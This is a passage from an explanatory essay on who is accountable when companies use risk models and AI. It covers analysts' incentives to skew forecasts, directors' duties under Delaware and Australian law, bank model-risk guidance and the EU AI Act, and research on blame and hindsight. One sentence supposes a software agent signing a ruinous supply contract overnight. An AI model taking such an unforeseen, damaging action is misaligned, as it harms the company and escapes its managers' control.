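Suppose a company penalises an analyst by squared error, as in the Brier score, but counts errors on failed projects twice as heavily. An analyst who believes the plant has a 46% chance of success then minimises the expected penalty by reporting 30%. The model's 30% could therefore come from an analyst whose honest estimate is above break-even. The analyst could lower the estimate by choosing a more pessimistic set of comparable plants or a stricter definition of success, without openly changing the final number.

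This incentive may affect weather forecasts. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim found in 2008 that when the American broadcaster The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. A plausible reason is that viewers complain more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine. But a broadcaster finds out the next day whether it was wrong, unlike a company that rejects a plant.

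### Remedies

JPMorgan's case suggests that people shouldn't control the model that assesses their own projects. For the plant, an analyst outside the division should choose the comparison cases, check the sponsor's inputs and run the model. The analyst should also keep a record of every run, so that the board can see whether 42% was the only result or the best of ten. The drawback is that the sponsor may know things the analyst doesn't. The sponsor should therefore be able to submit evidence, but someone else should decide how it enters the model. Separation also achieves little if the reviewers approve a model despite noticing its weaknesses, as JPMorgan's did.

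Rewarding accurate forecasts helps less than it might seem to. Suppose a company deducts $100,000 times the squared error from the sponsor's pay. A sponsor who believes 35% but reports 40% to reach break-even adds only

$100,000 × 0.05² = $250

to the expected deduction. If approval is worth $50,000 to the sponsor, $250 won't keep the report honest. Forecast scores are more useful for people who gain nothing from approval, such as the analyst, provided that the company weights both kinds of error equally.

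For sponsors, it makes more sense to tie rewards to the project's outcome. If the sponsor earns $60,000 when the plant succeeds and loses $40,000 of deferred pay when it fails, their expected gain, like the company's, is positive only when the chance of success is above 40%. This is hard in practice because the outcome isn't known for five years, and managers who fear losses may stop proposing good projects. Promotions and larger budgets that immediately follow approval would also have to count towards the $60,000, or the sponsor would still gain too much from getting a bad plant approved.

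Scoring rejected proposals would reduce the analyst's incentive to exaggerate risk, but this is possible only when someone can observe what happened to those proposals. Venture capital firms often can, because other investors may fund the companies they decline. Bessemer Venture Partners publishes an "anti-portfolio" of successful companies it turned down, including Google and Airbnb. This list is a poor way to judge past decisions because it omits the rejected companies that failed. A fair record would include every rejected proposal whose outcome is visible.

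A company seldom learns how a rejected plant would have performed, unless a competitor builds something similar. But it can learn from smaller decisions, such as store openings, by approving a few randomly chosen proposals that fall just below its usual standard. If it approved ten and they lost an average of $50,000 each, the test would cost $500,000. The company would then find out whether its model is too pessimistic about proposals near the cutoff.

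## Who is responsible for the decision?

Suppose the board overrides the model, builds the $40m plant and loses the money. Asking who was responsible can mean asking who or what caused the loss, who has to answer for the decision, who deserves blame, or who is legally liable. Answering for a decision means explaining it to people entitled to question it, such as shareholders. Someone is legally liable if a court can order them to pay damages or penalise them in another way.

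Someone or something can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. If a storm delays construction, the storm causes the loss, but the chief executive still has to answer for the plant, though she may deserve no blame if she checked everything carefully. An analyst who hid an unfavourable result deserves blame even if the plant succeeds, though he may never be sued. A model helps to cause a loss if its wrong estimate changes the board's vote. A chatbot can also give reasons when asked, but nobody can dismiss it or collect damages from it.

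### Does a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The argument has five premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a result only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
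2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator has it if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer has it if the machine is faulty.
3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can fully predict or check what it will do.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it has information they lack or works too fast.
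5. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory.

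Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but sets this aside as a different point. For a company using a risk model, this point matters most. The people who chose the model, supplied its inputs or relied on its estimate can be asked to explain those choices, because they controlled them even if they couldn't predict the estimate.

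The fourth premise also fails for the plant. The model only gives a number, and the leaders have weeks to question it, rerun the model or ignore the result. Matthias adds that a machine's good average performance doesn't guarantee against errors. That is true, but a board that builds a plant with a 60% chance of success has accepted a 40% chance of failure and is responsible for accepting it.

This reply shows that someone is answerable, but not that anyone is to blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. If the board tested the model, checked its inputs and still lost the money, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as in any honest business failure. The gap is more troubling when an AI system acts alone. If a software agent signs a ruinous supply contract overnight, the managers who gave it that authority must answer for doing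 so, but they may not have been able to foresee the contract.

### Blame without control

The opposite problem is that a person with little control takes the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

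One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and the reactor partly melted down. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They made serious mistakes and received much of the blame, although other people had designed the misleading display.

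A company can create a moral crumple zone without intending to. Suppose a regional manager must approve 200 of a model's stocking recommendations a day, has two minutes for each, and needs written permission to reject one. The manager signs every decision, but the people who set up the process have more control over the results. An analyst is in a similar position if the sponsor supplies the plant's construction schedule and the analyst has no authority to change it.

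Senior leaders can also approve a decision without knowing the assumptions behind it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how important qualifications can disappear as analysis passes between people and AI systems, even if each does competent work. For the plant, the analyst might report a 30% chance of success, with a range of 12% to 54%, assuming ordinary staffing. An AI summary drops the staffing assumption, a manager's briefing drops the range, and the board sees only "30%". The board may then treat the figure as the chance of success under its own plan, which uses the company's best engineers. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often this happens, but a company can easily reduce the risk by requiring the range and main assumptions to appear next to the number.

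Many governments require human oversight of algorithms to keep people in control. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, since they often defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. The bail judges whose overrides increased misconduct are an example. Oversight can even do harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm seem safe and shifts responsibility from the agency that adopted it to the employee who operates it.

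Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. A company could apply the same test by checking whether its leaders improve the model's estimates for past projects. If they don't, their sign-off only makes the decision look safer.

### Dividing the tasks

People can answer for a task only if they know that it is theirs and have the authority to do it. For the plant, the company could divide the work like this:

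| Task | Who does it | What they have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what the model predicts | The board, advised by the analyst | Whether the definition of success covers what matters |
| Build the model | An analyst outside the sponsor's division | The method and the choice of comparable plants |
| Validate the model | Someone who did not build it and can stop its use | Known errors and limits |
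| Control the inputs | The analyst, using evidence from the sponsor and others | What goes in and what stays out |
| Set the break-even probability | The finance director | The estimated costs and returns behind it |
| Set the tolerance for loss | The board | How much the company can afford to lose |
| Override the model | The board, or the chief executive below a fixed amount | The written reason for the override |
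| Review the outcome | A director or auditor who neither proposed nor approved the plant | A fair account of the decision |

Small companies won't have eight different people for this and don't need them. It matters most that the sponsor doesn't control the inputs and that nobody reviews their own decision. The override record also has to name a person rather than a committee, so that a reviewer knows whom to question.

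#### Should machines estimate and people decide?

This common formula has advantages. Shareholders can question, dismiss and sometimes sue a director. The formula also separates prediction from working out payoffs, as Agrawal and colleagues do in their model. A board that proceeds despite a 30% risk estimate can then say whether it doubts the number or accepts the risk.

People make important decisions before a model produces an estimate. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its designers had chosen to predict healthcare costs as a substitute for illness. This was the wrong choice because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The algorithm predicted costs well, and so it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Correcting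 this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The plant's model predicts whether the company will get back $100m within five years. It leaves out injuries during construction and what would happen to a town that came to depend on the plant. Leaving these out may be right for a financial estimate, but someone chose to do it, and a board that receives only the final number may not realise that.

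The formula also gives people too much to decide in some settings. Honouring the car-parts buyers' overrides reduced profitability overall, so for thousands of small, repeated decisions it may be better for people to set a rule and let the model apply it. In other settings, the formula gives people too little to estimate. The merchants who adjusted demand forecasts improved profits by helping with the estimate. A board that has approved a model's last fifty recommendations without asking a question is only nominally making the decisions.

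A company can have people choose what to predict and how much each result matters, let both people and models help with the estimate, and make a named person answerable for the decision.

### What directors owe under Delaware law

Delaware's company law matters well beyond the state because about 68% of America's 500 largest companies by revenue had their legal home there in 2022 (Mojica, 2026, *AI In The C-Suite*). Its courts apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. While the presumption holds, a judge won't second-guess the decision, even if it lost a lot of money. Directors lose this protection if they have a conflict of interest, act in bad faith or are grossly negligent in informing themselves.

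The leading example of poor preparation is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute presentation by its chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court found that they had breached their duty by not informing themselves properly, even though the sale price was almost 50% above the recent market price. The following year, Delaware allowed companies to adopt charters that protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

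These rules do not automatically favour either the model or the leaders. A board is in a strong position if it reads the 30% estimate, questions the analyst and writes down why it disagrees, and in a weaker one if it leaves the estimate unread.

#### Can directors rely on software as an expert?

Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on information from officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies when they rely on information from any other person whom the company selected with reasonable care and whom they reasonably believe to be an expert on the matter. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2010) lists lawyers, economists and investment bankers among the experts whom directors commonly consult.

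Mojica argues that an AI system fits none of these categories because the law protects reliance on a person, and that every case so far has involved information that humans produced. California's equivalent rule also covers only specified kinds of people, according to JD Supra.

For the plant, the answer may depend on who presents the estimate. If the company's analyst runs the model, checks it and reports the result, the directors are relying on an employee, which section 141(e) covers. A director who asks a chatbot at home is not relying on an employee or expert. The case is harder if a consultant pastes a chatbot's answer into a report. Mojica asks whether directors are protected when their experts rely on AI, and Delaware law has not settled this. The directors would be wise to ask the consultant what they checked.

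Reliance also has to remain reasonable over time. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026), a board that adopts an AI system and never reconsiders its reliance may get little protection from section 141(e). This matters when the company approved a model years ago and the model has since become less accurate.

Directors can also be liable for failing to oversee the company, under the 1996 *Caremark* decision. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of important risks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this doesn't require them to understand how a machine-learning model works internally. The standard is so forgiving that it may protect directors who have a poor system. Mojica imagines a board whose AI catches only 40% of possible illegal payments and suggests that the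 directors might still escape liability, because they had a system. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI.

#### Could directors have a duty to consult a model?

In *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, Helleringer and Möslein (2025) predict that the duty to be informed will grow into a duty to use AI. They think directors should typically be expected to compare their strategies with an AI's prediction. German law requires directors to act on "appropriate information", and Helleringer and Möslein ask how a board could meet that standard without digital tools.

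They also allow a board to weigh the cost of information against its benefit, and note that predictions are of little use when no relevant data exist. One of their examples is Coca-Cola's use of AI in marketing, where a company can learn from millions of customers. There is much less data to learn from when planning a new plant. Still, counting how many of 20 similar plants succeeded takes little effort, and a board would find it hard to explain why it hadn't done so.

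#### A chief executive and a chatbot

The games publisher Krafton bought the studio behind *Subnautica* and faced a possible further payment of $250m. Its chief executive asked ChatGPT for a strategy to avoid paying (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026, in *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a Delaware court found that Krafton had broken the purchase agreement by dismissing the studio's leaders without valid cause and taking control of the studio. The court reinstated the studio's chief executive.

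According to Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, the Krafton case was a contract dispute, so it didn't settle whether directors can rely on AI under section 141(e). But it shows that a conversation with a chatbot can become evidence. eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) quotes the judge's observation that Krafton's chief executive admitted deleting relevant ChatGPT logs. If leaders ask a chatbot how to justify a plant they have already decided to build, a court may later read the question.

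### What directors owe under Australian law

Australia has a similar business judgment rule, but it is in a statute. To rely on it, directors must act in good faith, have no material personal interest, inform themselves to the extent they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, considers it extremely doubtful that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could use this defence. He gave this view in a lecture, so it doesn't bind any court.

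The belief has to be the director's own. Australian judges have held that a belief can be rational even if the reasoning behind it is unconvincing, as long as that reasoning is arguable. This could have the odd result that a director who overrides an accurate model for a weak but genuine reason has a defence, while one who follows it without thinking does not.

Australian law also lets directors delegate their powers only to a person, which excludes software. If they rely on advice from an employee or expert, the law presumes that this was reasonable only if they acted in good faith and assessed the advice independently. Bell asks how a director could independently assess advice from an AI whose data and reasoning nobody can inspect. For the plant, directors could at least compare the estimate with the 20 past cases and ask what would change it.

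Bell suggests that boards should require managers to disclose when they have used AI in a report, how they obtained its output and what they did to verify it. He thinks boards may sometimes need AI to handle large amounts of data, but he rejects the idea that they must consult everything available. In his view, a board should ask whether it has enough reliable information to decide.

### Bank supervisors and the EU AI Act

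American bank supervisors' best-known guidance on managing the risk of faulty models was SR 11-7, from 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30bn in assets. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

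The guidance keeps "effective challenge", critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. JPMorgan's review of its new value-at-risk model did not meet this standard. The Federal Reserve also recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, monitoring the model as conditions change, and naming the people responsible for each stage. A bank that urgently needs a model before anyone has validated it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

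The guidance excludes simple arithmetic, so a bank that divided 6 successes by 20 past projects would probably not be using a "model", but a financial simulation would usually qualify. It also excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents because they are changing quickly. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) discusses the supervisors' plan to ask for public comments on both. Until the agencies add to the guidance, a bank's leaders have the least detailed guidance for some of its newest tools. The guidance doesn't apply to a manufacturer, but the manufacturer can still use effective challenge for its plant.

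Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These rules address some of Green's concerns, but a company can meet the training and authority requirement without showing that its overseers improve decisions.

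The duty rarely applies to corporate strategy. The law generally treats AI used for hiring, credit scoring of individuals and border control as high-risk, but not AI used to estimate whether a new plant will make money. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that although the law doesn't directly regulate boards, its emphasis on oversight and traceable decisions will change what courts expect of directors. It may take years of cases to test that prediction.

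The high-risk rules also start later than planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Who gets blamed after a bad result?

Courts may defer to directors' judgement, but colleagues, shareholders and the press don't have to. Most experiments on blame concern doctors. Mark Pezzo and Stephanie Pezzo (2006) asked medical students and undergraduates to read about a doctor whose decision had turned out badly. The participants found the doctor less at fault if the doctor had agreed with a computer's advice or followed it against their own opinion. They blamed a doctor who had rejected the computer's advice about as much as one who had not used a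 computer.

Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) ran a larger experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor's legal liability after a treatment caused harm. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, a doctor who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than one who rejected it. But a doctor who gave the standard treatment after rejecting an AI's unusual recommendation got no similar protection. People therefore seem to consider both whether the doctor followed the AI and whether the treatment was standard.

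Neither experiment involved a board, and reading a short story about a doctor is different from losing money on a real plant. But the results suggest that overriding a pessimistic model, building the plant and failing is the hardest decision for leaders to defend, because they both departed from the advice and took an unusual step. If they follow the model and reject the plant, usually nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded.

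This encourages defensive decisions, in which people protect themselves by choosing an option that is worse for the organisation. In a 2019 study, Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a public administration. About 80% said that at least one of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive.

Suppose a chief executive personally gains $150,000 if the plant succeeds and loses $100,000 if it fails. They will want to build whenever the chance of success is above 40%, just as the company should. Now suppose that failing after an override doubles the personal loss to $200,000. They will then build only if the chance is above

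200 / (150 + 200) = 57%

The plan to use the company's best engineers gave the plant a 48% chance of success and an expected value of $8m, but this chief executive would reject it.

Blaming leaders too little for following a model causes the opposite mistake. If the model gives a 60% chance of success and the plant fails, the chief executive can cite the model, so the personal loss might be only $50,000. The chief executive then gains on average by building whenever the chance of success is above 25%. A chief executive who privately knows that a major customer is about to leave, and that the true chance is 30%, still gains $10,000 on average by staying quiet, while the company loses $10m on average. To avoid both mistakes, the company should judge a failure the same way whether the leaders followed the model or overrode it, by asking what they knew and what they did about it.

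### Judging the decision by what was known then

People find it hard to judge a decision fairly once they know the result. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people read about a surgeon who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. They rated the decision better when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the surgeon knew the same things in both cases.

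Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and others whether the city had been negligent in not paying for it before a flood. About a quarter of the people looking ahead thought the precaution was necessary, but more than half of those looking back thought the city had been negligent. Instructions meant to counteract hindsight made no significant difference.

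Telling a reviewer to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough. The company could instead give the decision file to an outsider who doesn't yet know what happened to the plant. The file would contain the estimates, evidence and reasons the board recorded at the time. The reviewer would write an assessment before learning the result. This won't work if the failure was widely reported, but it could work for many smaller projects.

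Reviewers should eventually consider outcomes, because they contain some information about the people who made the decision. Suppose a careful leader approves plants that succeed 60% of the time, a careless one approves plants that succeed 30% of the time, and a reviewer thinks a particular leader is equally likely to be either. After one failure, the chance that the leader is careless rises only from 50% to 64%. Finding that the leader never read the customers' letters of intent would be much stronger evidence of carelessness.

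A reviewer should consider what the leaders could have found out with reasonable effort, as well as what they knew at the time. The people at the Challenger meeting can fairly be criticised for ignoring the undamaged flights, because those records already existed. In the plant decision, a reviewer can fairly ask why nobody phoned the largest customer, but shouldn't blame the board for missing a recession that few people expected.
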